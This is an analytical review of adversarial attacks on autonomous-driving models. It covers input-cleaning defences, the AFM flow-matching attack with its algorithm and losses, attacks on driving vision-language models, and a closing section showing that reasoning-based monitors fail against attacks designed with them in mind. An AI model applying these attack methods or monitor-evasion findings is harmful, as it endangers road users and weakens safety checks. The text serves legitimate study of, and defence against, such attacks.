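Another defence processes every image before it reaches the model, to try to remove any perturbation. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on openpilot's end-to-end model, using recorded video. The attacks altered the part of the image showing the vehicle in front, to make the model misjudge its distance. The table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The last column gives the error with weak random noise instead of the attack. A positive error means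 the model overestimated the distance.

| Cleaning method | Auto-PGD, within 20 m | Auto-PGD, at 60–80 m | Random noise, at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −21.3 | −24.2 |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 | −5.3 |

Randomisation removed most of the error at close range, where it matters most. But at 60 to 80 metres, it made the vehicle ahead seem more than 20 metres closer than it was, even when the image contained only harmless noise, so the car might brake for no reason. The diffusion model had smaller side effects, but it took one to two seconds per image, while the simpler methods took about 20 milliseconds. Adversarial training gave similar protection at close range without extra processing time.

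*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) reports the same problem with lidar data. The researchers tested a lightweight cleaning method on a demonstration vehicle and judged a larger generative one impractical for real-time use on NVIDIA Orin, a computer built for cars.

The earlier linear example shows why reducing the number of brightness levels helps so little at close range. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of 8, and the attacker raises a value by 2. The rounded value stays the same in three cases out of four and rises by 8 in the fourth. The average change is still 2, so when thousands of such changes push the steering in the same direction, the total remains about 10.6°.

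Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours works better in that example. If the directions in which neighbouring pixels affect the steering are unrelated, the original perturbation loses eight-ninths of its effect and moves the steering by only 1.2°. Chen and colleagues tested only attacks that, like this one, ignore the cleaning. An attacker who knows about the averaging can compute the gradient through it and choose the best perturbation for the combined system, which raises the effect to 2.9°. Real models also respond to broad shapes that averaging preserves, so an attack on them would probably lose less of its effect. In the example, though, the attacker would need a budget of about 7 grey levels instead of 2 to get back to 10.6°, and most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study could detect changes of 4 levels.

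## Adversarial Flow Matching and the frontier between success and visibility

Averaging neighbouring pixels weakens the attack in that example because the perturbation changes each pixel separately. Generative attacks, which alter an image's compact code instead of its pixels, tend to make smoother changes. Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), which Zeng and colleagues published in May 2026, is a generative attack on driving models. They believe it is the first attack on such models to use flow matching, a method for generating images. Geng and colleagues had already used flow matching to produce their camera images of dangerous traffic, but AFM keeps the original scene and makes small changes meant to mislead the model.

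### From noise to an image in one step

AFM starts with an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder network turns the code back into an image. Encoders of this type often reduce a 256-by-256-pixel colour image from 196,608 values to 4,096. The decoded image looks much like the original but loses some fine detail.

Flow matching, which Lipman (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced, can generate new codes from random noise. In its common form, training mixes a real code z₀ with noise n:

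z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · n, with t between 0 and 1.

As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from the code to the noise, at velocity n − z₀. The network receives only the mixture and t, and learns to predict this velocity. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocities back to t = 0, usually in many small steps.

The steps have to be small because different pairs of code and noise can produce the same mixture. The network can only learn the mean velocity of all those pairs, so the path it generates usually curves. Suppose the data consist of two equally common numbers, −1 and 1, and generation starts from noise of 0.5. At t = 1, this noise is equally likely to be paired with either number, so the possible velocities are 1.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.5. A single full step backwards leads from 0.5 to 0, halfway between the two valid answers. With images,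 such a step would produce a blurred average of the training data. With small steps, the path in the example bends towards 1 and ends there.

Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, avoid the small steps by training the network to predict the average velocity u over a whole stretch of the path, from time r to time t:

u(z_t, r, t) = (1 / (t − r)) · ∫ v(z_τ, τ) dτ, integrated from r to t.

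In the example, the path runs from 0.5 to 1, so its average velocity is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. One step now gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which is a valid answer. Computing the integral for every training example would take too long. Multiplying both sides by t − r and differentiating with respect to t gives an equation without an integral:

u = v − (t − r) · du/dt.

Training can compute the right-hand side from the ordinary velocity and the network's own rate of change.

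AFM can generate in one step because its network has learned the average velocity along the generated path. Zeng and colleagues attribute one-step generation to the straight paths of flow matching, but the generated paths usually curve, as in the example.

### Two perturbations and three losses

AFM uses an autoencoder and a flow network that are already trained, and changes neither. For each camera image, the attack works as follows.

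1. Encode the image as z_clean.
2. Run the flow towards noise in one step to get z_mid, a code from which the network should be able to regenerate the image.
3. Add a latent perturbation δ_z to z_mid, compute the average velocity u from the result, and add a velocity perturbation δ_u.
4. Take one step back, z_adv = (z_mid + δ_z) − (u + δ_u), and decode z_adv into an image.
5. Pass this image through part of the driving model, compute the loss, and adjust both perturbations to reduce it. Clip every value in them to between −0.03 and 0.03.

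The attack repeats steps 3 to 5 fifty times. The limit of 0.03 applies to the code and the velocity, not to the pixels.

The two perturbations are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Zeng and colleagues describe δ_u as steering the flow, but because the step has length 1, δ_u only shifts each number in the final code by up to 0.03. The effect of δ_z also depends on how the flow network responds to it. The published ablation varies only ε, so it can't show whether the attack needs both perturbations.

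The loss has three parts:

L = −3 · L_feat − 4.5 · L_attn + 6 · L_stat.

L_feat is the squared change in the driving model's image features. Features from the lower 45% of the image, where the road usually is, count three times as much as the rest. L_attn measures the same change but gives more weight to features that had high attention values in the clean image. Minimising L makes both changes as large as possible.

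The attention weighting may have very little effect. The weights are a softmax of the attention values divided by 4.5. If those values lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most e^(1/4.5) ≈ 1.25 times the smallest, so L_attn would weight all parts of the image almost equally.

L_stat is the difference between the standard deviations of the attacked and clean codes, and is meant to keep the image realistic. It is a weak safeguard on its own, because shuffling the numbers in a code would ruin the picture without changing the standard deviation. The limit of 0.03 probably does more to preserve the image.

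None of the three losses uses the planned path. AFM therefore resembles the encoder attack in *Off the Rails*, which did less harm than DERAIL to all four planners. AFM's advantage is that the attacker does not need the planner's weights.

### Which attacks reach the frontier

Zeng and colleagues tested AFM on TransFuser and on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives from camera images alone. SimLingo divides each image into tiles, converts the tiles into features and passes those to a language model. The test frames came from simulated driving data that the two models' developers had collected for training.

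An attack counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or departed from the lane by more than a set distance, which the paper doesn't give. The other attacks were FGSM, PGD, PerC-AL, NCF and DiffAttack, which alters an image's code inside a diffusion model. The table shows results for TransFuser in common scenes (ordinary highway driving) and for SimLingo by day. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean a closer match to the original image.

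| Attack | TransFuser: success | LPIPS | SSIM | SimLingo: success | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 0.370 | 0.708 | 79.5% | 0.407 | 0.745 |
| PGD | 92.0% | 0.359 | 0.732 | 95.5% | 0.346 | 0.795 |
| DiffAttack | 60.1% | 0.165 | 0.871 | 60.0% | 0.110 | 0.939 |
| PerC-AL | 97.1% | 0.694 | 0.196 | 71.4% | 0.089 | 0.973 |
| NCF | 15.3% | 0.256 | 0.879 | 32.3% | 0.219 | 0.917 |
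| AFM | 88.2% | 0.141 | 0.881 | 87.1% | 0.074 | 0.961 |

An attack is on the frontier if no other attack beats it on both success and visibility. When visibility is measured by LPIPS, the frontier for TransFuser consists of AFM, PGD and PerC-AL. The other attacks are not on it because PGD beats FGSM on both measures, and AFM beats DiffAttack and NCF on both. An attacker who cares most about hiding the change would choose AFM, and one who cares only about success would choose PerC-AL, even though its images hardly resemble the originals. The same three attacks are on the frontier when visibility is measured by SSIM.

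For SimLingo, which attacks are on the frontier depends on how image quality is measured. By LPIPS, only AFM and PGD are on it, because AFM beats PerC-AL on both visibility and effect. By SSIM, PerC-AL is on it too, scoring 0.973 to AFM's 0.961. AFM beats every other attack on image quality in these scenes only by LPIPS and FID, though Zeng and colleagues state the claim without that limit. Human judges could have settled the disagreement between the measures, but the study had none. In the ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected, no automatic measure reliably predicted which individual images people would find suspicious.

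AFM's loss of effectiveness relative to PGD also varies. On TransFuser, AFM's success rate in common scenes was only 3.8 percentage points below PGD's. In complex scenes, with dense traffic at junctions without signals, AFM succeeded in 69.4% of cases and PGD in 85.0%. On SimLingo by day, AFM's success rate was 8.3 points lower, but it moved the planned path by only 3.4 metres on average, half of PGD's 6.8 metres. Every deviation past the threshold counts equally towards the success rate, although larger ones may be harder to correct.

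The frontier also reflects only one setting for each attack. PGD can run at any pixel budget ε, and the paper doesn't state which one it used. A weaker PGD would score better on LPIPS and succeed less often, but its success rate might fall only slightly. In the DERAIL tests, a budget of 4/255 already produced 78% of the total rise in collisions. If a weaker PGD still succeeded on 90% of SimLingo's frames with an LPIPS of 0.07, AFM would no longer be on the frontier. To test this, researchers would have to run every attack at several budgets and compare the curves.

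Zeng and colleagues did this only for AFM. As its ε increased, the success rate and LPIPS rose and SSIM fell. Above the default of 0.03, success improved only marginally, while image quality fell noticeably further. DERAIL's results levelled off similarly, so for both attacks, increasing the budget soon makes the attack more visible without making it much more harmful. But Zeng and colleagues chose AFM's default with this trade-off in mind, and the other attacks may not have had equally favourable settings.

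### Stalled cars and cars off the road

In the closed-loop test, SimLingo drove ten of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The attacks altered one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten routes with no recorded failures. "Blocked" means that the car stood still for a long time when it should have moved.

| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Blocked | LPIPS |
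|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% | 0.594 |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.525 |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.117 |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% | 0.237 |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.184 |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.075 |

NCF would be the most harmful attack if judged by route completion alone, but its cars never got going, so they didn't leave the road or hit anything. The cars under FGSM drove the farthest and had the most collisions. Across all six attacks, the more an attack reduced route completion, the fewer collisions its cars had.

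Part of the reason is that a car that drives farther has more chances to hit something. Dividing collisions by the share of the route completed gives about 6 per full route for FGSM, 9 for AFM, 10 for PGD, 12 for DiffAttack and 13 for PerC-AL. These figures are rough, especially for DiffAttack, whose cars covered only a twentieth of their routes. Even so, AFM does not seem to have been unusually likely to cause a collision over a given distance, though it led the other attacks in making cars leave the road.

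The frontier therefore depends on the measure of harm as well as the measure of visibility. With LPIPS as the measure of visibility, it looks like this:

| Measure of harm | Attacks on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Lost route completion | AFM, DiffAttack, NCF |
| Off-road rate | AFM |
| Collisions per route | AFM, PGD, FGSM |

AFM is on all three frontiers because it has the lowest LPIPS, but only on off-road rate does it beat every other attack outright.

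Zeng and colleagues usefully distinguish "static freezing", in which the car stops, from "active hijacking", in which it makes dangerous movements. NCF is a clear case of freezing. AFM fits the hijacking category less neatly, because it also left the car blocked on six of the ten routes, only one fewer than FGSM, PGD or DiffAttack. The two kinds of failure can occur in the same drive, since a car that leaves the road may then get stuck. The off-road rate of 40.1% is an average of ten separate rates, so it doesn't mean that four cars in ten left the road.

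Freezing can still be dangerous in fast traffic, and an attacker could use stalled cars to block a street. But a car that never leaves its starting point is less dangerous than one that drives off the road, even though it scores worse on route completion.

The open-loop test had largely missed NCF's effect. By day, NCF counted as a success on only 32.3% of SimLingo's frames, the lowest rate of the six attacks. The test counts collisions, road departures and large lane deviations as successes, and a plan to stay put usually involves none of these. A test for attacks that stop a car would also need to count unjustified stops.

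NCF's result raises a doubt about the closed-loop test. If nine frames in ten had been clean, the car should have moved off at least briefly on some route. Zeng and colleagues call their method a "temporal persistence strategy", which might mean the altered image or its perturbation stayed in use until the next attack. If so, the car would have received altered images nearly all the time, and the results would be poor evidence for the paper's claim that intermittent attacks are enough.

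By LPIPS, three of the other attacks were also much more visible in the closed loop than in the open-loop daytime test. The score rose from 0.407 to 0.594 for FGSM, from 0.346 to 0.525 for PGD and from 0.089 to 0.237 for PerC-AL. It hardly changed for AFM and DiffAttack, and fell slightly for NCF. Different scenes may explain this, or the attacks may have used larger budgets in the closed loop. If they did, that test would have overstated how visible these three attacks need to be.

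### What the attacker needs

Zeng and colleagues call AFM a gray-box attack because it uses only part of the driving model, the Transformer backbone, which uses attention to turn images into features. AFM needs the backbone's gradients, and computing them requires its weights. SimLingo's backbone comes from the publicly available InternVL2, so an attacker might have a close copy if training for driving changed it little. The paper doesn't test this.

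The paper goes further in its conclusion and states that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. The evidence is a transfer test, in which the researchers computed perturbations on one of the two models and used them against the other.

| Attack | Success, SimLingo to TransFuser | Success, TransFuser to SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.4% | 47.2% |
| PGD | 8.4% | 50.7% |
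| DiffAttack | 12.6% | 48.4% |
| PerC-AL | 3.4% | 45.8% |
| NCF | 8.6% | 45.0% |
| AFM | 12.8% | 46.7% |

When attacks were transferred from SimLingo to TransFuser, AFM succeeded in only 12.8% of cases, compared with 69% to 88% when the attacker had TransFuser's own backbone. AFM had the highest rate of the six attacks, but possibly by only one image. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 476 images, and if that was the number tested, AFM succeeded on 61 and DiffAttack on 60. AFM's advantage in visibility is clearer here, with an LPIPS of 0.022 against DiffAttack's 0.114.

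In the other direction, AFM did much better, at 46.7%, but all six attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate. AFM came fourth and moved the planned path the least, by 1.19 metres. NCF succeeded in 45.0% of cases, more than the 25% to 32% it achieved when the researchers computed it directly on SimLingo. Since perturbations usually weaken in transfer, something other than the attacks may have caused many of SimLingo's failures. For example, SimLingo may drive poorly on images prepared for TransFuser, whatever the attack. Running it on unaltered images in the same format would show how often it fails without an attack.

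The study also does not show that the Transformer is the shared weakness, because it tests only two models and both contain one. If AFM transferred equally well to a model without a Transformer, the Transformer would not explain the transfer.

Similar attacks transfer better between image classifiers. *AdvFM* (2026) also perturbs the velocity field of a flow-matching model. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, perturbations from one classifier fooled seven others in 50% to 60% of cases on average, depending on the source classifier. Those classifiers all took the same type of image and sorted it into the same categories. TransFuser uses lidar as well as cameras, and it differs from SimLingo in image format and output, so weaker transfer is not surprising.

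Speed is another obstacle. AFM takes about 6.7 seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card, and a camera running at 20 frames per second records 134 more frames in that time. AFM generates each image in one step, but its search repeats that step 50 times and backpropagates through the decoder and the backbone each time, which takes about 0.13 seconds per repetition. AFM is faster than DiffAttack, the nearest comparable attack, which takes 10 to 11 seconds, but slower than PGD, which takes less than two.

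Attacking only one frame in ten still leaves just half a second between attacks at that frame rate, and AFM needs 13 times as long. The closed-loop results therefore depend on a simulator that can pause while AFM computes each attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest ways around the delay, but tested none of them outside the digital environment. A trained generator could avoid the search for each image. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a flow-based attack of this type in *Dual-Flow*, though not for driving models.

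### The effect of encoding and decoding

AFM changes the image even when both perturbations are zero, because the autoencoder and the flow lose some detail. The paper doesn't test images that go through the same encoding, flow and decoding without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of the path deviation comes from the optimised perturbations and how much from a slightly blurred or altered picture.

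The algorithm implies that this loss is not zero. Both perturbations start at zero, and the feature losses measure squared distance from the clean image's features, so a perfect reconstruction would give the search a zero gradient at the start. Unless the code adds randomness that the paper doesn't describe, the search gets its first direction from the reconstruction error.

For TransFuser, that error may account for much of the visible change. AFM and DiffAttack both regenerate the image, and their SSIM scores in common scenes were similar (0.881 and 0.871). TransFuser's image is only 160 pixels high, so distant cars and lane markings cover few pixels and may lose their shape in compression. If regeneration alone lowered SSIM to about 0.89, the perturbation would be subtler than AFM's score implies, and an attacker with a better autoencoder could make AFM's changes harder to see.

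The same control could also make AFM look weaker. If regenerating an image without attacking it already led TransFuser off course in 40% of scenes, the optimised perturbations would add only 48 percentage points to reach 88.2%. The transfer results are some evidence against a figure as high as 40%. AFM also regenerated the images it transferred from SimLingo, and TransFuser failed on only 12.8% of them. But those images had an SSIM of 0.995, so they had lost far less detail than the images AFM made to attack TransFuser directly.

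A second control would replace the optimised perturbations with random ones of up to 0.03. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on robot-control models that plan movements by flow matching, makes a similar comparison with a random patch of the same size as the optimised one, to separate the effect of the attack from that of covering part of the view. It also measures success relative to the tasks the robot completes without an attack, which excludes failures that would have happened anyway. For AFM, the same approach would mean reporting failure rates on the same frames with the original image, the regenerated image, and random changes to the image's code.

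## Attacks on driving models that use language

SimLingo contains a language model, but AFM attacked only its image features. Other driving models take instructions such as "turn left at the intersection", answer questions about the road or write a short explanation of the path they plan. An attack on these models has to work across different wordings. A perturbation that causes a wrong answer to "What should the car do next?" may not affect the answer to "Is it safe to keep going?", even though both questions concern the same decision. The attack may also have to work on successive frames, as a universal perturbation does.

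How many wordings an attack must work under depends on where the car gets its instructions. Passengers can phrase a request however they like, but navigation software may send the same sentence every time. An attacker who knows that sentence has to mislead the model under only that wording.

Language also makes an attack's success harder to define. An attack can cause wrong text, a wrong planned path or wrong driving, and one may not lead to the next. A model that describes a red light as green may still brake for the car in front. Most of the studies below measure text, and only two measure driving.

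### ADvLM and its set of instructions

In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced ADvLM, which they describe as the first attack designed for such models. They tested it on three models: DriveLM, which answers questions about single images; Dolphins, which answers questions about video clips; and LMDrive, which follows written instructions and drives in CARLA.

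ADvLM looks for one perturbation that makes an undesirable answer y* likely for every frame v and every wording t in two chosen sets:

maximise Σᵥ Σₜ log p( y* | v + δ, t ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

To build the set of wordings, GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, rewrites each question. ADvLM then prefers a new wording t′ with a low value of

B = SE(t′) + β · ( 1 − cos(t, t′) ).

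SE is semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers all mean the same thing. The cosine compares word vectors for the old and new wordings. With a positive β, minimising B favours wordings close to the original, so the second term reduces variety, although the researchers intend it to promote variety. Any variety probably comes from GPT-4V.

ADvLM chooses its "pivotal" frames from attention maps, which record how strongly the model uses each part of an image. It starts with the first frame of a clip, then repeatedly adds the frame whose map differs most from the average map of the frames already chosen. It uses six frames for Dolphins. DriveLM and LMDrive process single images, so they need no frame selection. The objective also includes simulated changes of viewpoint.

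The attack's effect seems sensitive to the number of frames. In a test that appears to use a transfer attack, Dolphins scored 42.6 without an attack, 42.3 with four frames, 39.5 with six and 41.7 with eight.

The budget is ε = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is about three times 8/255, a size that people in Redgrave and Czajka's study usually noticed. Larger budgets added little to the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues use SSIM only to compare attention maps, so they don't measure how visible the perturbations are.

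### Wrong answers under new wordings

The scores for DriveLM and Dolphins combine several measures of answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. With white-box access and one wording per question, ADvLM reduced DriveLM's score by 17.0 points and Dolphins' by 9.6. Ordinary PGD was nearly as effective, reducing the scores by 14.1 and 9.0 points. The difference between the attacks was larger when the researchers tested DriveLM on several wordings of each question and averaged the scores.

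| Wordings per question | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 49.1 | 44.8 |
| 5 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 50.5 |

With five wordings, PGD kept about 12% of its original effect and ADvLM 39%. Optimising over several wordings therefore helped, but the attack still depended heavily on the wording. If the set of five contains the set of three, ADvLM would have done no harm on the two added wordings, and PGD would have improved the answers to them by about 7 points. That improvement is implausible, so the two sets may contain different wordings.

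ADvLM damaged the fluency of DriveLM's answers less than PGD did. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker, because a driver may take longer to notice a wrong answer that reads well. Attacks on these models can therefore be visible in the text as well as in the image. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether drivers would notice the signs in either one.

The black-box test used perturbations computed on one of the two models against the other. DriveLM's score fell by 7.5 points and Dolphins' by 3.1, less than half the white-box effect in each case. Perturbations computed on DriveLM lowered GPT-4V's score more, from 49.9 to 35.1. All of these results concern text, so a lower score does not show that a planned path would have changed.

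### From answers to driving

The CARLA test does measure driving. The table shows averages over LMDrive's five runs of each test. The infraction factor is the penalty part of the driving score, and a lower value means worse driving. The other columns are probably counts per kilometre, as is usual for this benchmark.

| Attack | Infraction factor | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with fixed objects | Off-road |
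|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787 | 0.83 | 1.99 | 1.44 |
| PGD | 0.608 | 1.45 | 5.70 | 5.20 |
| ADvLM | 0.599 | 2.95 | 6.87 | 5.19 |

ADvLM caused about twice as many vehicle collisions as PGD, but the two attacks had almost the same infraction factor and off-road rate. Both made LMDrive drive much worse, although it already hit fixed objects fairly often without an attack. Because LMDrive takes one image at a time, the test gives no evidence that choosing pivotal frames improves an attack on driving.

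The researchers also ran Dolphins on a small test vehicle with the instruction "go straight", adding the perturbation digitally to the camera images. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten attacked runs and in none of ten clean ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The system gave a warning and braked within half a second in only two of those seven runs. The paper reports no runs with random noise of the same size, which at 25 grey levels might also have caused some failures.

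### Breaking the coherence between frames

ADvLM uses several frames but doesn't attack the relation between them. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) introduces STCA, an attack designed to target this relation. A video model needs it to tell, for example, whether a pedestrian crossed before or after a car stopped.

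STCA is a three-stage attack that uses two substitute models instead of the gradients of the models it targets. The substitutes place images and text in a shared space, where a picture and its correct caption lie close together.

1. Two models write captions for the video. A third, CLIP, keeps the best three captions and picks the 60 frames that match them most closely.
2. A spatial attack on the substitute TCL moves each chosen frame away from the captions. It changes only the boxes in which a detector finds objects.
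3. A temporal attack on the substitute LanguageBind changes only the areas where those boxes move between frames.

The third stage uses two losses:

L_text = average of cos( E(video), E(caption) )

L_temporal = average of cos( E(frame t), E(frame t + 1) )

E turns its input into a vector in the shared space. The attack has to lower both values, so that the video no longer matches its captions and successive frames no longer resemble each other. The paper describes maximising L_text, but that would bring the video closer to its captions.

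Video-LLaVA is both one of the captioning models and a target, so the attacker needs some access to it. The attack selects 60 frames, but the nuScenes clips contain only about 40, so the selection probably has no effect on them.

The spatial stage has a budget of 32/255 but takes only 20 steps of 1/255, so it can change a pixel value by at most 20 levels. The temporal stage can change a value by up to 16 levels. If its budget is measured from the output of the spatial stage, some values could change by 36 levels in total.

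The table gives success rates on 800 videos from BDD100K, a collection of recorded drives, and on 85 nuScenes clips. Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are general video models, and only Dolphins is built for driving.

| Target | BDD100K: PGD | Spatial stage | Both stages | nuScenes: spatial stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 47.2% | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.8% | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
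| Dolphins | 36.2% | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The temporal stage made the attack much more effective on the two general models, but it also made the images less similar to the originals. On BDD100K, SSIM fell from 0.93 to 0.82, and the attack became no more effective against Dolphins. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving scenes makes Dolphins more robust, but its different architecture could also explain the result.

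They call the changes imperceptible because of the SSIM scores, but they did not ask any viewers. Average SSIM is weak evidence because it hides local damage, especially here, where the attack leaves most of each frame untouched.

### Different words with the same meaning

STCA counts as successful if the descriptions before and after the attack share less than half of their words, measured as the number of words that appear in both descriptions divided by the number that appear in either. Two invented pairs of descriptions show how this measure can fail.

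| Before the attack | After the attack | Word overlap | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops for a pedestrian | A vehicle is braking because someone is crossing | 0.08 | Success |
| The light is red so the car should stop | The light is green so the car should go | 0.60 | Failure |

The first pair describes the same event, while the second reverses a driving decision. Some of the real changes matter. In one example from the paper, Dolphins first described a car that moved forward and then stopped, and after the attack described one that was driving forward. But the success rates don't show how often changes like this happened. As a control, running the model twice on the same clean video, or adding random noise, would show how much the wording varies without the attack. STCA's results are therefore evidence that the text changed and that some of it was wrong, but they don't measure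 effects on planned paths or driving.

### A texture that covers a vehicle

The Universal Camouflage Attack (UCA) covers the whole surface of a car with a visible texture, with no attempt to make it imperceptible. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the texture in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* and used a renderer to display it in simulated scenes.

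UCA targets two parts of Dolphins: the encoder, which turns the image into features, and the projector, which converts those features into a form that the language model can use. The loss is

L = Σₗ αₗ · cos( Fₗ(clean), Fₗ(painted) ) + λ · L_smooth,

where Fₗ stands for selected features in layer l and αₗ for the layer's weight. Minimising the cosine drives the features of the painted car away from those of the clean one. L_smooth penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. No question or answer appears in the loss, so the attacker does not need a set of wordings. This is what "universal" mainly means here, but it does not guarantee that the answer will be wrong for every question.

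The paper claims a 30% improvement over earlier attacks. This is a difference in percentage points between average success rates on three kinds of task.

| Task | Random texture | Best earlier attack on average (RAUCA) | UCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0% | 14% | 78% |
| Prediction | 0% | 40% | 56% |
| Perception | 0% | 18% | 28% |
| Average | 0% | 24% | 54% |

"Planning" refers to the driving advice that Dolphins gives in words. No car followed that advice, so the 78% is how often the text was wrong, not how often a car took a wrong path or crashed.

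The random texture reduced the average word-based similarity between the new and original answers from 1 to 0.60, yet none of those answers counted as wrong in the table. UCA reduced the similarity to 0.41, so about two-thirds of the change in wording could come from repainting the car in any pattern. This is a reason to distrust success rates based on word overlap alone.

Kong and colleagues placed the camera five or ten metres from the car and pitched it at 22.5°, 45° or 67.5°. The attack was weakest at the smallest angle. These angles probably point the camera down at the car. If so, even the smallest is steeper than the view from a car following behind, and the results may overstate the effect on a real driving camera. The researchers acknowledge that UCA works mainly with white-box access, and they include no viewer ratings. The smoothness term alone does not make a brightly patterned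 car inconspicuous.

### Garbled instructions

An attacker can also change the text and leave the images alone. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tests this on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write a short explanation and plan a path. It changes capitalization, scrambles words and adds character errors in the text the models receive.

A pixel budget does not apply to text, and changes to text are hard to make imperceptible because a reader can see even one wrong letter. The researchers instead require that the changed text stay readable and keep its meaning, as it might after a speech-recognition error. People in the car may never see the text.

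In open-loop tests with up to 100 tries per scene, the attack changed Alpamayo 1's explanation in 84% of cases and added more than a metre to its path error in 34%. The two kinds of change were only weakly correlated. The rate of planned collisions rose by 5.8 percentage points where the attack changed the path, but fell by 0.9 points where it changed the explanation.

In closed-loop driving on 50 clips, with one random corruption at each step, the car's path had a long enough stretch of extra deviation to count as manipulated in 72% of drives for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for its successor. Collisions rose much less, by three or four for Alpamayo 1. A simple filter that corrects spelling and removes stray characters roughly halved the success rate of attacks on the explanations, from 84% to 43%, but it can't help against altered images.

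### Whether the explanation gives the attack away

A written explanation could help a monitor detect an attack if the words changed whenever the attack made the path dangerous. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran an Alpamayo model on 1,996 scenes with and without noise, fog and poor lighting, and found an encouraging link between its explanations and its planned paths. When the explanation changed by even a word, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

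Those distances appear to combine all 64 points of the path. If so, a typical point moved by about 2.7 metres in the first case and 0.5 metres in the second. Changes in the explanation are also only loosely related to changes in the path. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but raised the average path error by only 5 centimetres, so a monitor that reacted to every new wording would often raise an alarm for little reason. The monitor would also need the explanation for the undisturbed scene, which a car under attack doesn't have.

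The link between a driving model's written reasoning and its planned path may not hold under deliberate attack, because the path need not depend on the text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from driving models barely changed their planning scores. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that existing driving evaluations don't directly test whether the reasoning explains the path. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an attacker has altered the images, the planned path can be unsafe even if the explanation is unchanged.

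A monitor could instead check whether the explanation and the path agree, which requires no clean copy. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for driving. This check should catch an explanation that describes a stop when the planned path continues. It would miss an attack that changed both consistently, for example by making the model describe the road as empty and drive accordingly.

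An attacker who knows about the check can aim for that result. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a similar check on models that control simulated robot arms. The check detected simple attacks almost perfectly, but did no better than chance against attacks designed with it in mind.
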